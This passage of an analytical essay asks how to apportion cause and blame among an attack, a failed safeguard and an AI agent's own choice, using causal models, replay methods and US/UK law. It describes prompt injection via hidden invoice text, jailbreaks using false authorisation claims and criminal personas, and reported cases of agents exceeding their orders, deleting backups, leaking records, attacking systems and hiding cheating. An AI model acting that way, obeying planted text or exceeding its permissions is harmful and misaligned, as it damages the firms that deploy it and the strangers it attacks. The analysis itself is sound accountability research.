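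Anthropic (2026) separates "harmful compliance", in which a model carries out a harmful request, from "agentic misalignment", in which it pursues motives of its own. Deciding between the three hypotheses would require measuring both in the same run. Researchers could give many copies of an agent the same job, copying the customer records, under five conditions:

- The job is permitted, and nobody attacks the agent.
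- The job is forbidden, and the agent is a version without trained refusals.
- The job is forbidden, and the user falsely claims to be running an authorised test.
- The job is part of a test that really is authorised, and the user says so.
- The job is forbidden, and the user gets it done by assigning the agent a criminal persona.

Every run would contain the same unmentioned opportunities for harm. Some, like the supplier's password, would fit the story about a test, but others, like hiding a mistake in the accounts, would not. Partway through, half of the agents given the false claim would receive proof that it was false. Each run would end with a harmless, unrelated task.

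If the lost-refusal hypothesis is right, the jailbroken agents will do no more unrequested harm than the unattacked ones. If false belief explains the excess, agents that heard the false claim will behave like those in the real test, trying the password, reporting the mistake, and stopping when they learn the truth. If the cause is a bad character, the agents would do both kinds of harm and might continue into the final task. The version without refusals is not quite the same model as the others, so its results would need to be interpreted more cautiously.

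The simulation would have to be convincing. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main experiment because it too often recognised that its surroundings were simulated.

### Refusals part-way through

Subverted agents sometimes refuse later requests, which is hard to explain if subversion gives them a thoroughly bad character. The agents that helped a novice break into 14 companies objected mostly when the attacker turned to making money from the data. The false-belief hypothesis predicts objections at that point, because extortion doesn't fit the story of an authorised test. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues report that agents obeyed most requests from people who did not own them, and one request led them to disclose 124 email records. But the agents refused requests that looked openly suspicious, such as one to hand over an agent's configuration files.

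This remaining restraint probably prevents some harm, though a jailbreaker can often get past a refusal by rewording the request. The restraint should protect more against planted instructions, because the person who planted them is usually not there to try again.

However, excess harm involves no request that the agent could refuse. The accounts agent might decline if someone told it to destroy the firm's backups, but still delete them on its own to make room for an export. Similarly, Mythos 5 often called the attack harmful when asked about it, but attacked in separate runs where it simply continued its task. Refusals in attackers' logs are therefore only weak evidence that an agent will restrain itself when choosing its own next step.

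### The attack's share and the training's share

If the accounts agent tries the supplier's password only because it believes the clerk's story, most of the excess is due to the attack. The clerk supplied the premise, and an honest security tester might have wanted the agent to take the same step. If the clerk has instead brought out a harmful character, more of the excess is due to how the developer trained the model, because the character was there before the attack. If the clerk removed only one refusal, the attempt on the password is ordinary overreach, which the agent might also have committed during normal work.

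When a jailbreak relies on a false claim of authorisation, the evidence suggests that the agent first complies because it believes the claim. It is much less clear that this belief explains everything the agent does afterwards. If the agent carries on after seeing proof that the claim is false, the claim alone cannot explain its conduct, and the way the developer trained it must explain the rest.

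## How can the attack, the safeguard failure and the agent's choice be separated as causes?

Courts usually start by asking whether the harm would have happened without a particular factor. If it would not have, that factor is a *but-for cause*. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) calls this perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases, in which people sue over injuries and losses. The test is simpler than assigning the attack and the model's training each a share in causing a deletion, which assumes that causes come in measurable amounts.

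In the invoice case, the accounts agent deleted the backups to make room for the export that the attacker had ordered through hidden text. Without the text, the agent would have had nothing to export. If its safeguards had worked, it would have ignored the text. If it had stopped and reported that the drive was full, the backups would have survived. The attack, the safeguard failure and the agent's choice are therefore all but-for causes. The but-for test can't rank them because it only shows whether the harm would have happened without each one.

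Many other facts also pass the but-for test. The backups would have survived if the drive had been half empty, or if the firm had never let the agent delete files. The law separates causes from background conditions, such as the oxygen a fire needs. According to *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, one way to draw the line is to decide which facts the analysis takes for granted and which it allows to vary. A full drive might seem like a background condition, but less so if the deployer knew that the drive filled up every week and that the agent then deleted files.

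### When the agent might have deleted the backups anyway

Agents also delete things when nobody is attacking them. Suppose the accounts agent archives the day's post at six every evening, and on the day of the attack the archive would need as much space as the attacker's export. The agent deletes the backups at three o'clock to make room for the export. Without the attack, it would have deleted them at six to make room for the archive. The attack therefore fails the but-for test, even though it led to the deletion that destroyed the backups.

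Philosophers call this *preemption*. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives the standard example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks accurately at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it, so her throw fails the test even though it broke the bottle.

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, developed an influential way to handle such cases. They describe an event with variables, such as whether Suzy throws, and with equations that show how each variable depends on the others. In Halpern's 2015 version, a factor is an actual cause of a harm if it meets three conditions:

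- The factor and the harm both occurred.
- The harm disappears if we change the factor while holding some set of other variables (possibly none) at the values they actually had.
- The factor contains nothing superfluous, so that "dropping a match and sneezing" does not count as the cause of a fire.

The second condition, written [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ, is that the harm φ does not occur if we change the factor X to some other value x′ and hold the variables W at their actual values w.

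In the archive case, the agent deleted nothing at six because the folder was already gone. If we hold fixed that the agent deleted nothing at six and remove the attack, the backups survive, so the attack is a cause. The archive job is not a cause, because without it the agent still deletes the backups at three, whichever actual facts we hold fixed.

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) objects to this way of holding facts fixed. To single out Suzy, we must imagine that Billy throws accurately and his rock still misses, which no one in the story could choose. The paper holds the two equally responsible. The objection is weaker in the backup example, because there we imagine the agent leaving the folder alone at six, which it could have done.

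The but-for test also fails when two causes are each sufficient and neither comes first. Suppose the agent reads two poisoned invoices in one batch, and either alone would have led it to delete the backups. Without one of them, the agent would still have deleted the backups, so neither is a but-for cause. Under the 2015 definition, the two invoices together are the cause and each is part of it. Earlier versions count each invoice as a cause.

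Under these refinements, the attack, the safeguard failure and the agent's choice all still count as causes in the original invoice case, because Halpern proves that every but-for cause is also a cause under all three versions of the definition.

### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a number:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

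Here k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the harm depended on this factor. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so k is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each winning vote is decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1.

What happened to the backups already depends on each of the three factors, so k is 0 for all of them and each scores 1/(0 + 1) = 1. The scores measure how close each factor came to being decisive. They add up to 3, so they are not shares of a whole.

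The scores also depend on what the analyst counts as one factor. Suppose the attacker plants the same text in ten invoices, any one of which would have been enough to cause the deletion. The deletion would depend on a given invoice only if the other nine were removed, so each invoice scores 1/10. If the analyst treats all ten as a single attack, that attack scores 1. The scores also depend on what the analyst may hold fixed. In the archive case, the attack scores 1 if the analyst may hold fixed the fact that no deletion happened at six o'clock. If the analyst has to cancel the archive job instead, that counts as one change and the attack scores 1/2.

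### Dividing the chance of deletion

An agent may delete the backups in one run but not in the next, so we can ask how much the attack, the safeguard failure and the agent's choice each raise the chance of deletion. The *Shapley value*, which economists devised to split the profits of a joint venture, can divide the total increase among the three. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies it to the chance of a harm.

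In the example below, A is the attack, the hidden text in the invoice. S is the safeguard failure, in which the deployer has switched off a program that screens documents and blocks risky commands. C is the use of a model prone to clearing obstacles instead of a more cautious one. All the numbers are invented.

| Factors present | Chance that the agent deletes the backups |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
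| A | 0 |
| S | 0 |
| C | 0.01 |
| A and C | 0.01 |
| A and S | 0.02 |
| S and C | 0.03 |
| A, S and C | 0.20 |

Removing one factor at a time from the full set overstates the total effect, because most of the danger comes from the combination and each removal counts that shared effect in full. Removing the attack lowers the chance of harm by 0.17, removing the safeguard failure lowers it by 0.19, and removing the agent's choice lowers it by 0.18. These effects add up to 0.54, far more than the 0.20 to be divided among the three factors.

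The Shapley value avoids this double counting. It adds the factors one at a time, records how much each raises the chance, and averages the results over every possible order. Formally, if v(J) is the chance of deletion when the factors in the set J are present, and there are n factors, the share of factor i is the sum, over every set J of the other factors, of

|J|! (n − |J| − 1)! / n! × [v(J with i) − v(J)]

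Three factors can be added in six orders:

| Order of adding | A adds | S adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, S, C | 0 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| A, C, S | 0 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| S, A, C | 0.02 | 0 | 0.18 |
| S, C, A | 0.17 | 0 | 0.03 |
| C, A, S | 0 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| C, S, A | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Total | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Average (total ÷ 6) | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The shares add up to 0.20. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use the same method to divide a group's blame among its members, because it is the only one that satisfies several desirable properties. Mu and Najib prove, among other properties of their version, that the shares add up to the total and that factors with identical effects get equal shares.

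The table also limits how many of the deletions could have happened without the attack. With all three factors present, about 20 runs in 100 would end in deletion, compared with about 3 in 100 without the attack. So at most 3 of those 20 deletions would have happened anyway, and the attack was a but-for cause of at least 17. An investigator usually can't tell whether the attack was a but-for cause of a particular deletion.

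### How the comparison moves the shares

Removing C means replacing the model with another one, since there would be no agent without a model. Somebody has to choose the replacement. The firm that lost its backups might compare the agent's model with the most cautious one on the market, as the figures above do, while the developer might prefer a typical rival. Suppose the typical rival would delete the backups in 14% of runs with the attack present and the safeguard off, compared with 2% for the most cautious model, and every other figure stays the same.

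C's contributions in the six orders are then 0.06, 0.01, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01. They total 0.18 and average 0.03. The same calculation gives averages of 0.08 for A (0.48 ÷ 6) and 0.09 for S (0.54 ÷ 6).

| Comparison model | Chance with A and S but not C | A's share | S's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Typical rival | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

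The agent did the same thing in both rows, but its model's share fell by more than half. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) suggests that such numbers may have no meaning on their own but can still rank causes. Here even the ranking is unstable, since C ties for first in one row and comes last in the other.

Mu and Najib measure everyone against the conduct that would make the harm least likely. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. If they had braked, the first would have failed to stop 20% of the time and the second 60%. The first car's share is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24, because braking was more likely to stop the first. The shares add up to 0.88 because there would still have been a 0.12 chance of a crash if both had braked. By that standard, the accounts agent should be compared with the most cautious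 conduct available, which favours the firm.

Splitting one factor into two also changes the shares. Suppose the agent can delete the backups only if the attack, the safeguard failure and the agent's choice are all present, so each gets a third. If the analyst divides the safeguard failure into a broken filter and a missing approval prompt, both necessary, there are four equal shares, and the safeguards' total rises from a third to a half although nothing about the event has changed. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* points out that disagreements about causes often stem from disagreements about the model. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) adds that people's views of causation can differ even when they agree on the equations.

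The example also treats the attack and the safeguard failure as separate events, as they would be if the deployer had already switched the safeguard off. In a jailbreak, the attack itself usually defeats the safeguard, so it makes more sense to treat the safeguard's weakness as the factor and compare it with a stronger safeguard that would have withstood the same attack.

### Replaying the agent with one factor changed

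Investigators could measure these chances by rerunning the agent. They would copy the firm's systems, restore the drive to its state that morning and give the agent the same post. In some runs they would remove the hidden text, and in others they would switch the safeguard back on or use a different model. A full Shapley division would need runs with all eight combinations of these three changes.

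*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool for tests of this kind. It restores a recorded run at a chosen step, where it can have the model make the same decision again, force a different action, replace the result of a tool call, edit the history or swap in another model. It then runs the agent from that point many times and reports how much the rate of bad outcomes changes, with a confidence interval.

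One replay proves little, since a hosted model's outputs vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because rounding differs with the number of requests a server is handling at once. About fifty replays of each kind would usually be enough to tell a 20% chance of deletion from a 3% chance, but telling 3% from 2% would take nearly 4,000 of each.

Where the replay starts also matters, because rerunning an early step reruns every later one, which can make an irrelevant early step seem to affect the result. Shah therefore looks for the last step where deciding again would still have changed the outcome. For the backups, that might be the agent's decision to free some space rather than the later command that deleted the folder.

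*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) edits what the agent sees at one decision point and holds the rest fixed, instead of rerunning the whole task. Full reruns take a lot of resources, and they are hard to interpret because later steps can diverge for unrelated reasons. Editing one decision point isolates the decision better but reveals less about what it would have led to.

Shah checked the method on artificial cases with known causes. In one, the failure occurred only if two steps both went wrong, and the method gave them nearly equal shares of 0.44 and 0.45. The demonstrations use simulated tools, and the method doesn't cover tools with real side effects. Replaying the invoice with a live email account could send the customer list out again.

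### The records investigators would need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what developers and deployers should record or make available after an incident. The table adapts that list to the three factors.

| Evidence | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The planted text or the attacker's full prompts | What the attacker ordered, and what to remove in a replay |
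| Filter logs, permissions and approval records | Which safeguard failed, and whether a person approved the step |
| The exact model version, its settings and the program that ran it | Whether the replay uses the same agent |
| Tool calls and results, memory, and the state of the drive | What the agent knew and did at each step |
| Access to the original model and to comparison models | How often another model would have done the same |

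Public accounts rarely include most of the information needed to separate these causes. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. From the public record, they could not tell whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for a trusted request or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway.

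Records may also disappear before anyone looks for them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had found a policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also had agreements with some business customers under which they normally stored nothing.

In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to determine what reports on compromised agents should contain. They want a tamper-proof copy of everything the model could read during the run, and a record of what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, whose permissions it used for each action, and how much autonomy it had in practice. Such a record might have settled whether the intruder at Monterrey's water utility approved Claude's password attack.

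EU law requires logs to be kept for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may be too short to catch an attack that builds up slowly. They add that a compromised agent might alter its own logs, so investigators need copies that the agent cannot change.

Even when records are complete, different organisations may hold them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, each company investigated separately, and they identified the source only when they connected their findings. Chocron and colleagues propose a faster way to make that connection. An authorised investigator places distinctive text where the agent will read it, and the company hosting the model searches its logs for that text. This can identify the account behind an agent that is still active, but it can't explain why the agent acted as it did. It also doesn't work if the attacker runs the model on their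 own machines.

### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

Asking the agent why it deleted the backups, or reading the reasoning it wrote at the time, may not reveal the cause. Ezell and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect the process that produced its actions. They also cite evidence that penalising a model for writing about cheating can teach it to hide the cheating. An explanation given afterwards is even less reliable, because the model may construct a plausible story from the transcript.

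If the accounts agent wrote that the backups were "old copies", this might be its reason for deleting them, an excuse or a mistake. Investigators could test the stated reason by replaying the run with the folder labelled as the firm's only backups. If the agent then leaves the folder alone, its belief that the copies were old probably mattered. If it deletes the folder just as often, something else explains the deletion. This is essentially how AISI's researchers tested Claude Mythos 5's claim that the maintainer it attacked was simulated.

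### Finding the decisive step in a long run

A long run may contain hundreds of steps, too many to replay one by one. Researchers are developing methods to find the decisive step from the transcript, the earliest step that introduced the error behind a failure. Later steps often look more suspicious. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that clicked the wrong link at step 12 and spent later steps on failed attempts to recover.

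The method has a language model read the transcript and checks how well the model's internal state at each step fits patterns learned from other failed runs. It gives higher scores to steps that fit poorly, then raises the scores of earlier steps that those steps seem to depend on. With the small open model Qwen3.5-9B, it found the right step in 23% to 62% of cases, depending on the test set, and outperformed every other method tested with the same model. On the hardest set, another method using GPT-4o did better, at 28%.

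Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *ReCast* that a model's raw internal states only partly separate root causes from other steps, so they trained a second system to make the difference clearer.

These methods are accurate enough to help choose which steps to replay, but not to settle a dispute. They also look for a single step that made a task fail, and the accounts agent completed both of its tasks, so they might miss the deletion.

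### A causal share is not a share of blame

Even if investigators had every record and agreed on the comparison model, the shares would measure only how much each factor raised the chance of deletion. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) reports general agreement that moral responsibility also depends on intention and knowledge. It adds that Shapley shares can assign more blame to whoever contributes more to a joint task, which may not match people's intuitions.

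Chockler and Halpern account for what a person knew by defining a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility the person should have expected given their beliefs before acting. Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner and only one rifle holds a live bullet, but nobody knows which one. The marksman who fired the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. An attacker who saw a 20% chance that the hidden text would lead to the deletion would have a degree of blame of 0.2. An attacker who never considered the possibility would have 0, unless we judge them by what they should have known.

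Blameworthiness also depends on the cost of acting differently. Friedenberg and Halpern multiply the difference an action makes by (N − extra cost) / N, where N sets how heavily cost counts. Suppose the deployer expected the attack and knew the invented odds. Leaving the safeguard on would have cut the chance of deletion from 0.20 to 0.01, a difference of 0.19. If N is 10 and leaving it on would have cost 1, the deployer's blameworthiness is 0.19 × 9/10 = 0.171. If it would have cost 8, blameworthiness falls to 0.19 × 2/10 = 0.038. The safeguard's causal share is 0.07 in both cases.

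None of these formulas includes intention. In the first calculation the attack has the smallest share, 0.06, even though the attacker is the only person in the story who set out to harm the firm. The formulas also don't determine whether the agent's choice counts in law as an intervening act, or whether people would see the agent as the main cause.

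## Is the attacker answerable for harm nobody ordered?

Intention is central to criminal law, but the causal formulas leave it out. The attacker behind the invoice clearly intended to steal the customer list, but may never have thought about the backups. Criminal and civil law can also give different answers, because a prosecutor usually has to prove what the attacker had in mind, while civil law allows the firm compensation for a wider range of unintended harm.

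### Intention and recklessness

People intend a result if they act in order to bring it about. In England, a jury may also find intention if the person knew the result was virtually certain. Recklessness requires less. In common-law countries such as the US and the UK, it means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, according to *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019). Continental European systems often have a related category, *dolus eventualis*, for someone who foresees a possible harm and is indifferent to it.

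An attacker who counted on the agent deleting the backups intended the deletion. One who had seen agents delete files to free up storage, and took the risk, was probably reckless. One who never thought about storage neither intended the deletion nor was reckless about it, even if the result delighted them, because approving of a harm afterwards doesn't create an earlier intention.

### The worm that copied itself too often

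In November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer. Morris wanted it to spread widely without attracting attention, so he designed it to check whether each machine already had a copy. Programmers could have blocked the worm by making their machines falsely report that they had one, so Morris made it copy itself anyway every seventh time it received that response.

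Morris had underestimated how often the worm would reach the same machine. Copies piled up, and computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed or froze. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000. Morris and a friend sent anonymous instructions for killing it, but the network was so clogged that the instructions arrived too late.

Prosecutors charged Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking. The offence then was intentionally accessing certain computers without authorisation and thereby causing a loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued that the government also had to prove that he intended to cause the loss. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed in *United States v. Morris* (1991). Congress had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage in the 1984 version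 of the offence, but in 1986 it put "intentionally" only before the access. The court concluded that only the access had to be intentional, and upheld a sentence of probation, community service and a $10,050 fine. Kerr notes in the *New York University Law Review* that another appeals court rejected the same argument about the 1994 version in *United States v. Sablan* (1996).

Like Morris, the attacker behind the invoice released something into systems they couldn't see, and it was hard to call back. The worm did what Morris had programmed it to do, though, whereas the agent chose to delete the backups. The court's reasoning makes this difference less important, since prosecutors who had proved an intentional break-in did not have to show that Morris predicted the harm. But the ruling interpreted one sentence of a statute, and Congress has since replaced that sentence.

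### Damage under the US and UK statutes

The current US Act, in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, has three damage offences:

- Knowingly transmitting a program, information, code or command, and thereby intentionally causing damage, carries up to ten years in prison for a first conviction.
- Intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and thereby recklessly causing damage, carries up to five years.
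- Intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and thereby causing damage and loss, carries up to one year, even if the person foresaw neither.

The ten- and five-year maximums apply only if the offence causes one of several listed harms, such as losses of at least $5,000 in a year. "Damage" includes any impairment to the availability of data, so deleting the backups qualifies. The third offence keeps the result in *Morris*, but its maximum is much lower than the one for intended damage.

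The second and third offences require access, and the attacker behind the invoice never logged in to anything. The agent opened the drive with permissions the firm had given it. *Morris* also helps the prosecution here, because the worm entered other people's computers and the court still treated this as access by Morris. The court also noted that Morris had exploited a mail program in a way unrelated to its intended function. A prosecutor could say the same of an invoice containing instructions for an agent, but it is uncertain whether a court would agree.

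The clerk who jailbreaks the firm's own agent may face less liability under the statute. Some of its other offences cover a person who "exceeds authorized access", but the offences of reckless and unintended damage cover only access "without authorization". If the clerk was entitled to use the agent, and it then deleted the backups unasked, the clerk might have committed neither of those damage offences. The offence of intentional damage would apply only if the clerk had meant the backups to be deleted.

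The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* puts more weight on the risk a person took. Under section 3, a person who knowingly does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer commits an offence if they intend to impair a computer, program or data, or are reckless about whether they will. Either way, the maximum sentence is ten years in prison, and no impairment has to result. The intention or recklessness need not concern any particular computer or data, and causing an act to be done counts as doing it. An attacker who lets an agent choose the targets therefore can't avoid liability by saying they didn't know which machine it would damage.

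Section 3 does not cover damage that the attacker neither intended nor was reckless about. The attacker would still be guilty under section 1, which carries up to two years in prison for causing a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access they know is unauthorised. That wording fits the invoice case better than the American wording does, because the attacker doesn't have to enter the system personally.

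| What the attacker thought about the deletion | US offence (maximum, first conviction) | UK offence (maximum) |
|---|---|---|
| Counted on it | Intentional damage (10 years) | Section 3, intention (10 years) |
| Saw a substantial risk and took it | Reckless damage (5 years) | Section 3, recklessness (10 years) |
| Never thought of it | Damage and loss (1 year) | Probably none for the deletion; section 1 for the theft (2 years) |

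The US column is for a case where losses reached $5,000 and a court would treat the planted text as unauthorised access. In the UK, a prosecutor might also argue that hijacking the agent is enough by itself to count as impairing a program. If a court agreed, section 3 would apply whatever happened to the backups.

### A partner who goes beyond the plan

An agent that improvises is more like a partner in crime than a computer worm is, and courts have long had to decide how far criminals are responsible for what their partners do. The English judge Michael Foster wrote in the eighteenth century that if A advises B to rob C, and B kills C during the robbery, A is an accessory to murder because the killing was a probable consequence. Later judges required more than a probable consequence. In an 1831 case, two men went out to steal apples, and one of them attacked a watchman with a bludgeon. The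 judge told the jury that the other man was guilty of the violence only if the pair had also meant to use extreme violence against anyone who tried to catch them.

In the 1980s the courts became stricter again, making an accomplice to one crime guilty of a second if they had foreseen that their partner might commit it. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule for England and Wales in *R v Jogee* (2016), where Lord Hughes and Lord Toulson held that foresight is evidence of intention but not a substitute for it. They objected that the old rule had required a less guilty state of mind from the accomplice than from the person who committed the crime.

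An accomplice's intention can be conditional. Bank robbers may hope not to use their guns but still intend to use them if they meet resistance. An accomplice also doesn't have to know exactly which crime will follow. Lord Hughes and Lord Toulson cite the case of a man who guided a car to an inn for a terrorist attack. He didn't know whether the attackers would shoot, bomb or burn the place, but it was enough that he knew they planned violence and that he meant to help them.

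An attacker who tells an agent to get the customer list "by any means necessary" is like the bank robbers, since the order allows for obstacles, while one who asks only for the list is more like the apple thief. The same reasoning helps when an agent picks its own targets. An order to rob any online shop it can break into covers whichever shop it chooses, but an order to copy one firm's customer list doesn't cover searching a supplier's records.

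The American natural-and-probable-consequences rule is closer to Foster's. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018), accomplices who know that some criminal scheme is under way can be liable for a further crime if it was a natural or probable consequence of the scheme they helped. Some US states have narrowed or rejected the rule. Where it applies, the attacker's guilt would depend more on how often agents delete files when they run out of space than on what the attacker foresaw.

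### An innocent agent, or a tool

Neither accomplice rule strictly applies, because an accomplice shares in someone else's crime and, under the law, an AI agent can't commit one. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, points out that an AI system has no legal personality and can't have a guilty mind as the law now defines it.

The law already covers offenders who act through someone who is not guilty. An adult who sends a young child to steal is guilty as though they had taken the goods themselves. Lawyers call the child an *innocent agent*. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* describes Gabriel Hallevy's proposal to treat AI systems the same way, and compares them to a dog whose owner orders it to attack. A weapon is a simpler case because it makes no choices, so nobody would mistake it for an accomplice.

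This comparison works well for directed harm but is incomplete for excess harm. Suppose the dog runs past the intended victim and bites a passer-by. The owner's order doesn't settle whether the owner is guilty of an offence for that bite. A court would have to look at the offence charged and decide whether the owner intended the passer-by's injury or was reckless about it.

The innocent-agent comparison still fits an AI agent better than the accomplice comparison, because it makes the attacker guilty of the crime without requiring the AI to be guilty too. But the attacker should be guilty only of offences for which they had the required mental element. *Jogee* remains a useful guide to inferring intention from a broad order.

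Planted text also lasts longer than most criminal advice. In a case from 1672 that Lord Hughes and Lord Toulson discuss, a man rode out with two others to commit highway robbery but left them before they robbed anyone. He was not guilty of the robbery, because his encouragement no longer had any effect. If the accounts agent saves the attacker's instruction and exports the list every month, it is still following that instruction, even if the attacker lost interest long ago.

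### What the firm could recover

The US Act also lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue the violator, if the losses reach $5,000 in a year or the case involves one of several other harms. "Loss" includes the cost of investigating the attack and restoring the data. Because the least serious damage offence doesn't require foresight, the firm could recover the cost of rebuilding its backups even from an attacker who never thought about them. If the firm relied on the $5,000 threshold alone, it could recover only economic losses.

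Under general US tort law, the attacker might argue that the agent's decision was an *intervening act*, a later act that comes between the attacker's conduct and the harm and relieves the attacker of liability. Under section 34 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of US law, when an independent act or a force of nature helps to cause a harm, a person is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made their conduct wrongful. A court applying this rule therefore wouldn't have to decide whether the agent's choice is more like a human act or a storm. Zipursky (2009) discusses the same basic idea as the "scope-of-the-risk standard".

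Whether the attacker is answerable for the deletion depends on how the court describes the risk that made planting the text wrongful. The deletion falls outside that risk if the only danger was a data leak, but within it if the danger was that a stranger's instructions would control a program that could delete files. The second description is more convincing, because the attacker took control of everything the agent could do, whether or not they knew what that was.

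Under section 33, a person who intends a harm is liable for it even if it was unlikely. People who cause harm intentionally or recklessly are also liable for a broader range of harms than careless people are. How much broader depends on their moral culpability, how serious a harm they intended or threatened, and how far their conduct fell below proper care. The attacker behind the invoice was stealing, so a court applying section 33 could well make them pay for the backups too.

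However, even an intentional wrongdoer is not liable for harm if their conduct did not increase the risk of it. Suppose the planted text delays the agent by ten minutes, and the agent then makes a routine payment just as the bank's system fails and loses the money. The payment would have gone through without the attack, but the attacker would not be liable for the loss, because the delay was as likely to avoid a fault as to run into one. The backups are different because the export used up space, which made the agent more likely to delete something.

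If the evening archive would have made the agent delete the same folder three hours later, the attack hardly changed the risk of losing it that day. The attacker could then argue that the limit applies, or at least that losing the folder three hours earlier matters little.

These sections may apply to the backups only by analogy. They belong to the part of the Restatement on physical harm, which starts from liability for physical harm that a person causes intentionally (Bublick, 2009). Courts may not treat deleted files as damage to physical property. The claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act avoids that problem.

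### Is it reckless to give an agent a broad goal?

If giving a subverted agent a broad goal is reckless in itself, attackers would be guilty of reckless damage in most cases where the agent causes harm they did not order. Happe, Cito and Wachter offer some support for this view in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026). They note that hacking agents choose their own targets and have an open-ended impact, and suggest that users who delegate authority to an agent remain responsible for its foreseeable actions. They set malicious hackers aside, but the principle seems at least as fair when applied to someone with no right to be in the system.

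Attackers also benefit from vague orders, which save them work and let them attack systems they don't understand. In Live Science's *Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it*, Loris Degioanni of Sysdig says much of what looks like autonomy is agents "filling in the blanks we leave for them". An attacker who gives vague orders on purpose has a weak excuse for being surprised by what the agent does.

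Getting past the safeguards strengthens the case against the attacker. In ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security executive at the software company Ivanti, compares AI companies to a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked. A jailbreaker is more like someone who picks the lock. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) suggests that a company could be reckless under the US Act if it deliberately disables guardrails while leaving a model connected to a network. That argument is stronger against an attacker who defeats the guardrails to break into computers.

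The main objection is that recklessness requires awareness of a particular kind of risk. Someone can know that agents are unpredictable without realising that one might delete backups. If general unpredictability were enough, nearly every attacker who used an agent would be reckless about nearly every result. The separate US offence for damage caused without recklessness, which carries a maximum sentence of one year, would then hardly ever apply to them.

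It is also unclear how large a risk must be for taking it to count as reckless. The Ninth Circuit's *Reckless Damage to a Protected Computer* (2019), a model instruction for US juries, lists recklessness as an element of the offence but doesn't define it. In *The Wreckage of Recklessness*, Rapp writes that US courts have also interpreted key parts of the tort definition inconsistently. In the invented figures used earlier, the attack raised the chance of deletion from 3% to 20%, but a real attacker wouldn't know either number.

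Punishing attackers for whatever the agent does also makes their sentences depend on luck. Two attackers might plant identical text with the same expectations, but only one of their agents might find a full drive. The UK's section 3 partly avoids this because it punishes attackers for taking the risk, whether or not any damage results, while the higher US maximum sentences depend on losses.

Some outcomes are also too remote for punishment to be fair. Planted text can stay on a web page for a year until a much more capable agent reads it. Happe and colleagues discuss a similar case where someone puts a new model into an old hacking tool, and the upgraded tool gets past safeguards that had been adequate. They argue that it is problematic to blame the toolmaker for results nobody could reasonably have anticipated. An attacker deserves less sympathy but may have foreseen just as little. English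 homicide law allows for such cases. Under *Jogee*, a person is not responsible for a death caused by an overwhelming later act that nobody in their position could have contemplated.

A broad goal is therefore good evidence of recklessness but shouldn't be enough to prove it alone. Lost files and crashed services are ordinary results of hacking, and most people who send an agent into someone else's system probably know that. Investigators would need more evidence to show that an attacker who asked for one customer list saw a risk that the agent would attack a stranger. They might find it in earlier chats where the same attacker watched an agent do that.

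Krook proposes new offences for knowingly bypassing an AI system's guardrails, which would let prosecutors punish the jailbreak without proving what the attacker foresaw. He also proposes holding users liable without proof of fault (strict liability) when a risk is common knowledge. Strict liability would make convictions easier, but it would also apply to novices who had never heard of the risk.

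### The intruder at Monterrey

Mexican law would govern the attack on Monterrey's water utility, so US and UK rules are only a comparison here. It is not known whether the intruder approved Claude's password attack on the server linked to the control systems. If so, the intruder intended to get in, and it wouldn't matter under US or UK law that Claude had the idea.

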